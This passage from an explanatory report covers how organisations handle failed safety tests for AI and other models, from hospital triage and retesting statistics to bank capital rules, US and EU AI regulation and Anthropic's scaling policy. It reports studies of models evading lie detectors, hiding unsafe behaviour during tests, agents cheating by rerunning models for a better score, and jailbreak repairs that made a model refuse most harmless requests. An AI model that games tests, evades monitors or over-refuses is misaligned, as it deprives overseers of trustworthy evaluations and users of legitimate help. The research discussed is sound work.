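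Zabolotnii suggests treating a missing record as a system failure rather than as paperwork to complete later. At the hospital, the message software would accept a verdict from C only after saving the log entry. If the log stopped working, nurses would read new messages in order of arrival until it was repaired. This wouldn't make C's verdicts more accurate, but nurses would have a record to check whenever C sorted a message.

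## Repairing and retesting failed candidates

While C runs under its exception, the supplier can repair it and submit a new version. A repair may be the best outcome for everyone, but each new version gives an unfit model another chance to pass by luck.

### How repeated attempts weaken a gate

Suppose an unfit model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If a supplier submits n unfit models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

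| Attempts | Chance that an unfit model passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

When a gate requires 95% confidence, only models right at the limit have this high a chance of passing by luck. Models slightly over the limit can still pass that way, but clearly worse ones, such as the ten in the earlier example that each miss 1.5% of urgent messages, rarely do.

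The same arithmetic applies if the supplier changes nothing and the hospital keeps testing C on new messages. BioPharm International describes a practice known as "testing into compliance", in which drug makers tested a batch repeatedly until one sample met the specification, then accepted the batch on that result.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to repair faults in language models, and scored every method on safety tests. They found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had run the same model again in the hope of a higher score.

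### Reusing the same test

A supplier who can see the test messages can pass a retest without relying on luck. Suppose the hospital sends the supplier the nine urgent messages that C missed, and the supplier adds a rule to recognise each one. The new version catches all 1,000 urgent test messages. But if C's true miss rate was 1.2% and the rules match no other messages, the new version will still miss about 1.2 emergencies a day.

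The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that once information from test data has reached the developer, the data can never again be a true test in the strictest sense. This can happen even if the developer sees only the scores, because a developer who keeps whichever changes raise the score will also keep some that only suit those test questions.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often this happens. They had a language model try to improve a program that predicts whether a piece of land has a particular type of forest. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers tested them all on the same 2,000 examples. They used another 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement.

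The simplest rule accepted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current version. Over 30 runs, this rule accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on the separate examples. With 10,000 test examples instead of 2,000, it still accepted 71 such changes.

The programs nevertheless became about seven percentage points more accurate, because the good changes outweighed the bad ones. Sun and colleagues also note that studies of real benchmarks have often found less overfitting than the theory's worst case. A few false acceptances may be tolerable when each lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point, but a single false acceptance in a safety check can put an unsafe system into use.

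### Keeping the gate strict

Sun and colleagues propose a rule under which the developer learns after each round only which change, if any, was accepted, and not the scores. The rule also requires stronger evidence in later rounds. In the same trials, it accepted about three changes per run, none of them falsely, and the final programs were as accurate as those from the simplest rule. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible tests also prevented false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples the programs improved by only 2.35 points.

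Hiding the scores works because it leaves few ways for the test data to influence the next candidate. With K candidates in each round and p acceptances in the first t − 1 rounds, the number of possible histories is

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had an acceptance. For example, nine rounds of eight candidates with two acceptances could have happened in 36 × 64 = 2,304 ways. The rule divides its error allowance among all of them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) takes a similar approach to updates of machine learning software.

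The hospital's case is simpler because it would stop at the first pass. If it tests one version at a time and tells the supplier only "fail", then there is only one possible history before the fourth test, which is three failures. The hospital therefore has to allow only for the number of attempts. It can do so by setting the highest acceptable p-value for attempt t at

0.05 / (t × (t + 1))

These thresholds add up to 5% however many attempts follow. The table applies them to a new test of 1,000 urgent messages.

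| Attempt | Highest acceptable p-value | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0 | 0.7% |

This is stricter than the method in the earlier examples, where the hospital divided 5% by the number of systems it had tested so far. That method is too lenient when the list keeps growing. If the hospital tests ten systems one at a time, the thresholds add up to more than 14%.

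The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a model the supplier really has fixed will probably fail again. A larger test makes this less likely. With 2,000 urgent messages, the model could miss nine on the second attempt and still pass, and a fixed model would pass about 46% of the time.

A limit on attempts also helps. If the hospital announces that it will test at most three versions, it can use a threshold of 0.0167 for each and allow three misses in each test. The supplier then has a reason to test each version thoroughly before submitting it.

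Testing on new messages is the best protection against the effects of reusing test data, since a rule written for an old message doesn't help with a new one. The hospital receives 1,000 urgent messages every ten days, and nurses eventually read them all, so getting fresh test data takes little extra work. But a candidate can still pass by luck on fresh data, so the hospital still has to tighten the thresholds.

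This works only if somebody counts the attempts. The decision record should list failed systems, repeat runs, and versions the supplier later withdrew. It can omit tests the supplier ran on its own data, because they reveal nothing about the hospital's messages. On a public benchmark, nobody knows how many attempts came before a good score, so the score is weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues also required a written description of each method and locked it before anyone saw the results, so that nobody could invent a reason for a lucky score afterwards.

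### Discarding a failed model or training it until it passes

After a model fails, a developer can discard it and try another approach, or train it until it passes. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on LessWrong (a forum popular with AI safety researchers), argued that these options are very different. It discusses tests for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

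It imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, of which only one in ten produces an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. For 100 models, the expected results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 aligned models | 9 | 1 |
| 90 misaligned models | 9 | 81 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. If the developer discards each failure and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. That is five times the chance without a test, but the developer needs five or six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

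Now suppose the developer adds the test to the training, so that the model is penalized for failing. The post assumes that every misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from one that passes. Training would then probably make that change without changing the model's goals. The 81 detectable models would become undetectable, and a model that passed would have only the original 10% chance of being aligned.

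The post compares this to trying to find a French speaker to give money to. Asking strangers to translate a sentence is a good way to find one, unless a poster has told them the sentence in advance.

The post concedes that real developers fall somewhere between the two cases, because they use earlier models' scores to decide what to try next. It also concedes that a weak test helps little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to about 2%.

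### Objections to the argument

The calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, calls this very unrealistic because the ideas come from the same community and may share mistakes. If they do, each failure should lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

In the extreme case, either all the ideas work (a 10% chance) or none do. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. A developer who keeps discarding models until one passes may therefore be waiting for a misaligned one to pass.

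The reply also argues that training on a test can improve the model. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

In the post's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Suppose training on the test made every model pass but also raised the share of aligned models to 60%. The test would no longer provide any information, but a model that passes would now have a 60% chance of being aligned. This might happen if early training shapes a model's goals before it can fake them.

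A developer that can afford only one training run can't discard the result and start again, so it may do better to use all its knowledge during training.

These objections show that training on a safety test is not always a mistake. There is still good reason to keep at least one strong test out of training, because a developer who trains on every test has no reliable way to find out whether the training worked.

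### Experiments with training on safety tests

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) obtained both honesty and evasion when they trained small language models using a lie detector, a program that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is deceptive. They deliberately rewarded lies that the detector missed, because human raters may prefer a pleasing lie they don't recognise.

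Under one training method, models became mostly honest if the lie detector caught more than about 90% of lies. With detectors that caught less than about 70%, the models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and usually escaped detection. Another method, which learned from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. The outcome depends on how good the detector is and how freely the model can search for ways around it. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking the result with a monitor that was not used in training.

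Chen and colleagues' experiment was closer to ordinary repair work. For each of ten faults, such as deception or flattery, their agents developed training methods using the scores from three to five tests, but never saw the test questions. For all ten faults, models trained with the top-scoring method did better than the untrained model on a further test that the agents didn't know about.

Repairs aimed at a single test did much worse. One team of agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the test it was using. On two other tests of the same fault, it closed the gap by 2% on one and widened it by 12% on the other. Three more teams each used a single test to work on jailbreaks, which are disguised harmful requests. All of them improved on their own test, but on average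 their best methods produced almost no improvement on the other tests.

Some of the jailbreak repairs raised the score by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers rejected such repairs because they also required the model to answer a minimum share of harmless requests. At the hospital, a limit on how many messages C may flag would similarly rule out repairs that make C flag too many messages.

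A developer can also retest a candidate with a different judge from the one used in training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used two AI models to score safety and helpfulness. Each agent was trained on one judge's scores and tested with the other, so it couldn't do well just by fitting the training judge's scoring.

### Repairs that hide a fault

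A model may also behave well only when it is being tested. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites demonstrations in which models hid unsafe behaviour during safety tests and continued to hide it after safety training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common repairs can confine bad behaviour to particular contexts without removing it. If the test doesn't include those contexts, the repair will seem to have worked.

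Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiments on larger models by rejecting any repair that made a model more likely to recognise a test. A message sorter like C probably can't recognise a test, but its test messages may still differ from real ones. The hospital could run each new version in the background on live messages, without acting on its results, and compare those results with what the nurses find. This would also provide new test data.

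A repaired model needs to retake every safety test, not just the one it failed, because a pass before an update can't guarantee safety after it. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that pass standard safety tests and then give harmful answers after a single training step on harmless data. These models were deliberately built to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens by accident.

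### Which version to repair

A developer also has to choose which version to edit. To test this choice with their permission-checking programs, Zhang and colleagues gave an AI editor six rounds to repair each of the 42 unsafe programs from the earlier comparison, again with two proposals per round. In one condition the editor changed the failed program, and in the other the correct original. It saw the results of all 24 public tests and up to two of the inputs that had caused failures. The failed program stayed in use until a proposal passed.

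| Editor | Unsafe after editing the failed program | Unsafe after editing the original |
|---|---|---|
| The three editors that had produced the failures | 14 of 42 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The three editors in the first row each repaired only their own failures. Devstral 2 succeeded from either starting point, and GLM 4.7 Flash did a little better with the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder. The choice of starting point therefore matters most for a weaker editor, and someone with a strong editor may gain nothing from starting again.

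Editing from the original programs had a large advantage because they were correct. The editor only had to avoid breaking them, rather than find the fault in a failed program. A supplier without a correct version could start from the safest one available. For example, the hospital's cautious model might be a better starting point than C if the hospital could still obtain it. The supplier would then try to reduce the flags without adding misses.

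Choosing a better version to edit doesn't protect anyone during the repair. With the first three editors, the program in use was correct in 56% of rounds when they edited the failed program and in 84% when they edited the original. When the researchers kept the original in use until a repair passed, the program in use was correct in every round, even though the editors were editing the failed program.

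### Changing the criteria after a failure

Sometimes the test is wrong. Suppose physicians reread the nine urgent messages that C missed and decide that six weren't urgent. C now has three misses, which is few enough to pass when three candidates are tested.

The physicians may be right about all six, but they looked only for errors that had counted against C. The 1,000 urgent messages came from a set of about 20,000, and the other 19,000 are labeled "routine". If one in 1,000 of those labels is wrong, the hospital has overlooked 19 urgent messages, and C may have missed most of them. A fair review would also cover a random sample of the other messages and hide C's verdicts from the physicians.

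According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006), a drug manufacturer must investigate a failed test result and find a valid reason before invalidating it. A contaminated sample might qualify, but the manufacturer can't discard a result just because it is unfavorable. The FDA issued a revised version of the guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production*, in 2022.

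The hospital could apply the same principle by correcting only faults that someone could have identified without knowing which candidates had failed, such as a wrong label or a broken file. Someone with no stake in C should confirm each fault. The hospital should then apply the correction to every system it tested, because A, B and the incumbent may have lost marks on the same six messages.

Raising the limit from 1% to 2% would be a different kind of change, because nothing was wrong with the test. The hospital would be accepting up to two missed emergencies a day instead of one. Based on the upper bounds calculated earlier, A and C would then pass and B would still fail.

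That may still be the right decision. A week of measurements might show that nurses working alone do more harm than a model at the new limit, much as WHO found that human readers fell short of its target for TB software. But changing the limit means accepting more risk, so the change needs a sign-off. A and C should also be tested on new messages, because the 2% limit was chosen after their scores were known.

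If the hospital tightens a rule instead, it should retest the systems that passed the old one. Zhang and colleagues repeated their archive experiment with Casbin, a working program for controlling access to computer systems. Choosing by stored scores again led to unsafe choices, this time in 12 of 24 histories, while choosing by the current tests led to a correct program in all 24.

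## Fallbacks prescribed by regulators

The hospital has had to work out its own fallback, but some regulators prescribe one in advance. The most detailed rules are for banks, which may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. If a model fails its tests, the bank must use the regulators' formula instead. The rules for AI in US federal agencies and in the EU also cover failures, but they mostly require an organisation to stop using the system, fix it or get permission to continue.

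### How banks measure trading risk

A bank that trades shares, bonds or currencies loses money when prices move against it. Regulators require it to have enough capital, mainly its shareholders' money, to absorb such losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets the international standards, which each country then puts into its own law.

A bank can calculate its capital requirement with the regulators' formula, called the standardised approach, or with its own model, which need not involve AI and usually gives a lower figure. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own model. The supervisor decides separately for each trading desk (a team that trades a particular group of products), and desks without approval use the standardised approach.

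### The tests for a trading desk

An approved desk has to keep passing two tests, which the bank repeats every quarter on about a year of data (250 trading days).

The first test, backtesting, checks the model's predictions of loss. Each day the model estimates the desk's value-at-risk (VaR), a loss that the desk should rarely exceed. The desk is expected to lose more than its 99% VaR on 1% of days, or two or three times a year, and more than its 97.5% VaR about six times a year. Each such day is an exception, and the desk fails if it has more than 12 at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A day also counts as an exception if the profit figure or the VaR is missing, so missing data can't improve a bank's result.

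The second test, profit-and-loss attribution, checks whether the model includes everything that moves the desk's profits. The bank takes the desk's positions at the end of one day and calculates how much their value changed the next day, once with the pricing system that produces its reported profits and once with the risk model. A model that ignored changes in companies' creditworthiness, for example, would show no loss on a day when corporate bonds fell for that reason.

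The bank then ranks the days from worst to best in each of the two sets of 250 daily figures and calculates the correlation between the rankings. It also finds the largest gap between the two distributions. If the pricing system shows a loss of more than €1 million on 46 days and the risk model shows one on 15, the gap at that point is 31/250, or 0.124.

| Zone | Correlation of ranks | Largest gap | What the desk uses |
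|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | And below 0.09 | Its own model |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | | Its own model, with a surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Or above 0.12 | The standard formula |

### One desk with four possible results

Suppose a bond desk needs €60 million of capital according to its own model and €100 million according to the standard formula. It is the only desk at the bank with an approved model.

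The surcharge for an amber result is a share, k, of the difference between the two figures:

surcharge = k × (standard figure − model figure)

k = 0.5 × (standard figure for amber desks / standard figure for all amber and green desks)

Here the only approved desk is amber, so k is 0.5 and the surcharge is 0.5 × (100 − 60) = €20 million, which is half of what the model would have saved.

| Exceptions at 99% | Exceptions at 97.5% | Correlation | Largest gap | Result | Capital |
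|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.07 | Passes both tests | €60 million |
| 9 | 21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | Amber | €80 million |
| 9 | 21 | 0.76 | 0.13 | Red | €100 million |
| 13 | 24 | 0.86 | 0.07 | Fails backtesting | €100 million |

A good correlation couldn't have made up for the gap of 0.13 in the third row, because breaching any one of the limits sends the desk to the standard formula.

A desk in the red zone can return to its model only after it reaches the green zone and has met the backtesting limits for the past 12 months. An amber result, which would have let the desk keep its model, isn't enough. If the desk failed because of 13 exceptions in one month, it may have to wait almost a year for them to drop out of the count.

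If a large desk fails the tests, a small desk that passed may also have to use the standard formula. The bank can use its own models only if at least 10% of its capital requirement for trading comes from desks that pass.

### How strict the tests are

The limits for backtesting a desk are lenient. An accurate model whose exceptions were independent would exceed the limit of 12 at the 99% level in about two of every million years. A poor model that exceeded its 99% VaR on 4% of days, four times as often as it should, would still pass that part of the test about 80% of the time. The limit is 4.8 times the expected number of exceptions. By the same ratio, the hospital would accept a model that missed 48 of 1,000 urgent messages.

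The hospital asks for strong evidence that a model is safe, whereas the desk test asks for strong evidence that a model is bad. That is less reckless than it sounds, since the bank has already had to convince its supervisor that the model has a record of reasonable accuracy. The Basel Committee also requires a stricter test of the model for the whole bank, with penalties that start earlier:

| Bank-wide exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
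|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the model |

The bank multiplies an average of its model's recent figures by this number, so ten exceptions can raise that part of the requirement by a third. An accurate model would have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, and the poor model in the earlier example would in about 97%. A graduated penalty suits uncertain evidence because a bank whose good model is wrongly flagged loses some money but keeps the model.

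The attribution test is more likely to reject a good model, especially on a desk that has reduced its risk. Suppose the value of a desk's positions typically moves by €1 million a day, and the risk model is typically off by €0.3 million. If both follow a normal distribution and the errors are independent of the price moves, the rank correlation is about 0.95. The desk then buys positions that offset most of its risk, which cuts its typical daily move to €0.3 million. If the model's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops to about 0.69, which is in the red zone, so the model fails even though the desk is much safer and the model is no less accurate in euros.

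### Exceptions that a supervisor can allow

A bank can't excuse itself from a failed test, but it may ask to disregard an exception caused by a risk it lacks enough data to model. It must already have separate capital for that risk, and that capital must exceed the whole loss. For example, if a desk loses €1.5 million on a day when its VaR is €1 million, separate capital of €0.8 million would not be enough, even though it covers the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeds VaR. The bank must document the cause, and the supervisor can object.

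Supervisors can also let desks keep using their models after a failure, but only in extraordinary conditions that affect several banks. In a financial crisis, accurate models at many banks might have too many exceptions at once. The banks would then have to update the models as quickly as practicable. It makes sense to keep this allowance narrow, since a crisis is also when underestimating losses would do the most damage.

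### Why the standard formula works as a fallback

The regulators wrote the formula before any model failed, and banks can apply it to every desk. A desk whose model fails can keep trading the next day because only its capital calculation changes. The hospital's nurses might take weeks to rebuild their capacity to read every message.

The cost also falls on the party whose model failed. In the example, the bank must hold another €40 million of capital until it repairs the model, so it has a reason to repair it even without a deadline. The supervisor can enforce the rule without having to choose between a bad model and no service. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, gives a similar rationale for the multiplier, calling it a "built-in positive incentive" to keep the model's predictions accurate.

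This incentive disappears if the formula gives a lower figure than the model. A desk that needed €100 million under its own model and €80 million under the formula would reduce its requirement by €20 million if it failed the test. The Basel rules partly address this by forbidding banks to leave a desk out of the approval process because the formula gives a lower requirement, but a desk that fails the test still moves to the formula. The UK's regulator has proposed letting banks, with permission, cap the requirement from their models at the standard formula's figure, which would remove this reason to fail.

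Regulators consider the formula an acceptable baseline across many banks, though it may also be inaccurate for a particular desk. A hospital would need similar confidence in its nurses before switching to them automatically.

### Banking rules that are still waiting to start

The Basel Committee finished these standards in 2019, but several major financial centres still don't apply them. In the EU, they take effect on January 1, 2027, after two postponements. In the UK, the rules on banks' own trading models start on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the other new Basel rules, according to HM Treasury. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026, but it had no deadline, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026).

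Regulators have also weakened the attribution test before it takes effect. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lets desks that fail the test keep their models until December 31, 2029. Banks still have to calculate the results, but only for monitoring. The exemption doesn't cover backtesting. The Commission adopted the act on June 4. According to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council could object within three months, extendable by another three.

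The UK may do the same. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) describes a proposal to make the attribution test non-binding for three years instead of one. The PRA asked for responses by September 18.

The Commission gives two reasons for its exemption. The first is that several desks have had difficulty passing the test even where the model may not be at fault. This is a reason to repair the test, as the example of the desk that reduced its risk suggests. The second is that other countries have made the test non-binding, which could put EU banks at a disadvantage. This reason is unrelated to the quality of the models. It resembles the marginal-risk argument in AI, since a regulator relaxes a rule because regulators elsewhere are less strict.

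The same act reduces the capital required under the fallback by multiplying the main component of the standard formula by 0.9 until the end of 2029. If the bond desk's whole €100 million came from that component, its requirement would fall to €90 million, and failing would add €30 million to the bank's requirement instead of €40 million. Banks that would need more capital under the new rules may also scale their requirement down to roughly its old level. For a bank that does this, one more failed desk might add little or nothing to the requirement.

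Many banks have decided not to seek approval for their models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the standard formula. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief has done little to encourage banks in Europe to use their own models. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect further reform to increase the use of banks' own models only slightly.

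A reliable fallback can therefore become the normal arrangement if the tests are hard to pass and the fallback isn't much more expensive. That may be acceptable for bank capital, since the formula still requires banks to hold some. But relying on the fallback also means that the consequences of failing the tests have taken effect less often than the age of the standards suggests.

### US federal agencies

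OMB's 2025 memorandum, known as M-25-21, covers a much wider range of systems, from medical tools to software that detects benefit fraud. It doesn't set one accuracy limit for all of them. Instead, an agency that uses high-impact AI must follow these minimum practices:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected results in the real world
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and the person accepting the risk signs
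- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

If a use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. The memorandum also requires a plan to stop using AI that performs below "an appropriate level", but each agency has to decide what that level is.

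Suppose a federal hospital used candidate C with the nurse check. The system would be presumed high-impact because it assesses patients' risks. The hospital's own gate allows two misses in 1,000 urgent messages. Four misses would exceed that limit but would not automatically break the memorandum's rules, whereas failing to test C at all would. Complying with the memorandum therefore doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, and a safe system can still fail to comply if it hasn't been assessed.

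The memorandum doesn't specify what replaces a discontinued system, but it requires the impact assessment to compare the expected benefits of AI with the agency's existing process. That process is an obvious fallback if the agency still has the staff to run it, though the comparison doesn't show whether those staff could take over at short notice.

### Waivers from the federal rules

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its context and explain in writing why following the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

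OMB sets further conditions:

- The officer may not delegate the decision.
- The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence.
- The officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid, reassess it if conditions change significantly, and may revoke it at any time.
- The agency must publish a summary of each waiver as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has none.

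Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process carries over from the previous administration's guidance.

These conditions make a waiver harder to forget than an informal exception, but they do less to ensure that the decision is independent. The memorandum makes the chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its risks, so the officer who grants a waiver may also have an interest in keeping the system running. OMB doesn't have to approve the waiver and receives the report only after the decision.

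The second ground for a waiver could also reward poor preparation. An agency that has let its trained staff go can more easily argue that stopping a failed system would obstruct critical operations than one that has kept enough staff to manage without it. It would be better to grant such a waiver only with a plan to restore the missing fallback.

A pilot doesn't need a waiver, but it must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's chief AI officer must certify it. The agency must let people choose whether to take part where possible, and must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could call a large deployment a pilot unless its chief AI officer objected.

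When the deadline passed on April 3, 2026, agencies seem to have relied more on retiring or relabelling systems than on waivers. Even the waiver for the Los Alamos search tool only removed a review, so it wasn't a decision to accept a known error rate.

Relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than obtaining a waiver for it. If the system falls into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, an official must explain in writing to the chief AI officer why it doesn't meet the definition. The agency must publish a summary of that decision, as it must for a waiver, but no one has to certify the decision every year. A low number of waivers could therefore mean good compliance, a narrow view of what counts as high-impact, or both.

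### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for AI systems in particular high-risk uses. For the most capable general-purpose models, the main guidance on failed safety tests is Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

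Commitment 4 applies to large-scale risks, including help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. A company that has signed must take these steps:

1. It defines measurable levels of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
2. It explains how it will use those levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is adequate.
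3. It compares the model with its criteria and adds a safety margin for uncertainty.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements after the test, weaknesses in the test and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 42%. If users of earlier models found ways to raise such scores by ten percentage points, the company should assume that this one could reach 52%, so the model fails. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, so another company could use five points and pass the same model.

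If the risk isn't acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It may have to withhold the model, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and assess the risks again. The code doesn't prescribe a substitute for customers who were using the model. An earlier model may be available, but the code doesn't require the company to keep one ready.

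Commitment 4 has no waiver for a model whose risks are unacceptable. But each company writes the criteria in its own framework, so a company under pressure could relax them instead of asking for an exception. It would have to explain the change and give the updated framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The commitment's value therefore depends heavily on whether the office challenges weak criteria.

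The AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the company no longer decides alone whether to deploy.

### Permission before an assessment is finished

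High-risk AI systems must go through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the AI Act's requirements, before anyone sells or uses them in the EU. A provider that has reason to think a system already on the market doesn't meet the requirements must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, can allow a system to be used before its assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The permission lasts for a limited time and applies only in that country, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

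The authority may give permission only if it concludes that the system meets the act's substantive requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and risk management. Article 46 therefore allows a system to be deployed temporarily while its paperwork is unfinished, but not if it has failed those requirements.

Other EU countries and the Commission have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the permission unjustified after consulting those involved, the authority must withdraw it.

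In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to people's lives, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission if they request it during or soon after the use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. That rule discourages them from using the system first and relying on the results whatever the decision, but it can't reverse what officers have already done.

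Article 46 would probably be of little help to a European hospital that wanted to use C. If C counts as a medical device, the article doesn't apply, and the hospital's supplier would have to use the separate exception in medical device law. If C is only a system for emergency triage, the supplier normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so skipping it temporarily might not save much time. The article will also have little practical effect until the requirements for high-risk systems start to apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

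### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Test | After a failure | Who can allow an exception | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel trading rules | Numerical limits for each desk | The standard formula, or a surcharge for amber results | The bank's supervisor, in rare conditions | Start in the EU in January 2027 and for UK models in 2028, with the attribution test suspended in the EU act and a similar UK proposal |
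| M-25-21 | Minimum practices, with performance levels left to agencies | Stop using the AI safely | The agency's chief AI officer | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
| Code of Practice, Commitment 4 | The company's own risk criteria, with a safety margin | Withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, then repair and reassess | Nobody, but the company can revise its criteria | Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 |
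| AI Act, Article 46 | The act's requirements for high-risk systems | No permission for early use | A national authority, only for an unfinished assessment | Little effect until December 2027 |

Only the Basel rules provide a standard substitute. Regulators could write one because every trading desk needs an amount of capital, which one formula can calculate for all of them. A benefit-fraud detector, a patient triage tool and a chatbot do different jobs, so no single formula could replace all three.

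Regulators could still require each organisation to name its own substitute and prove that it works. OMB could add a line to the impact assessment where agencies state what will run if the AI has to stop and when they last rehearsed the switch. A health regulator could let a hospital use a triage model only while the hospital has enough nurses to read patients' messages without it.

The financial incentive would be harder to copy in hospitals. A bank pays for the extra capital when its model fails, but when a hospital's model fails and the nurses are slow, the burden falls on patients, who wait longer. Regulators who made hospitals fall back automatically would need to measure that delay and hold the hospital responsible for it, for example by requiring extra staff until the model passes.

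## What frontier AI developers promise and what they have done

The EU's Code of Practice lets each company write its own risk criteria. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, had published their own criteria before the code existed, mostly about catastrophic harm.

Their gates work differently from the hospital's. A company first tests what a model can do. A high score means the company needs stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft and software that stops dangerous requests. The model fails the gate only if those safeguards aren't ready.

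### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. If safeguards fell behind, Anthropic could keep this promise only by pausing and continuing to use its existing models.

The conditions for a pause became less exact over time:

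- In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It would instead make a case that a model was far enough below the danger thresholds. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer.
- In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it built models at the level below.
- In May 2025, it narrowed the list of attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, by leaving out sophisticated insiders.

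Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for instance, that the few employees able to steal a model added little risk because the danger came mainly from large numbers of users. Other revisions added thresholds and more outside advice. But by mid-2025 an outsider would have found it hard to prove that Anthropic was obliged to pause.

### Public goals instead of a promise

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Three things replaced it:

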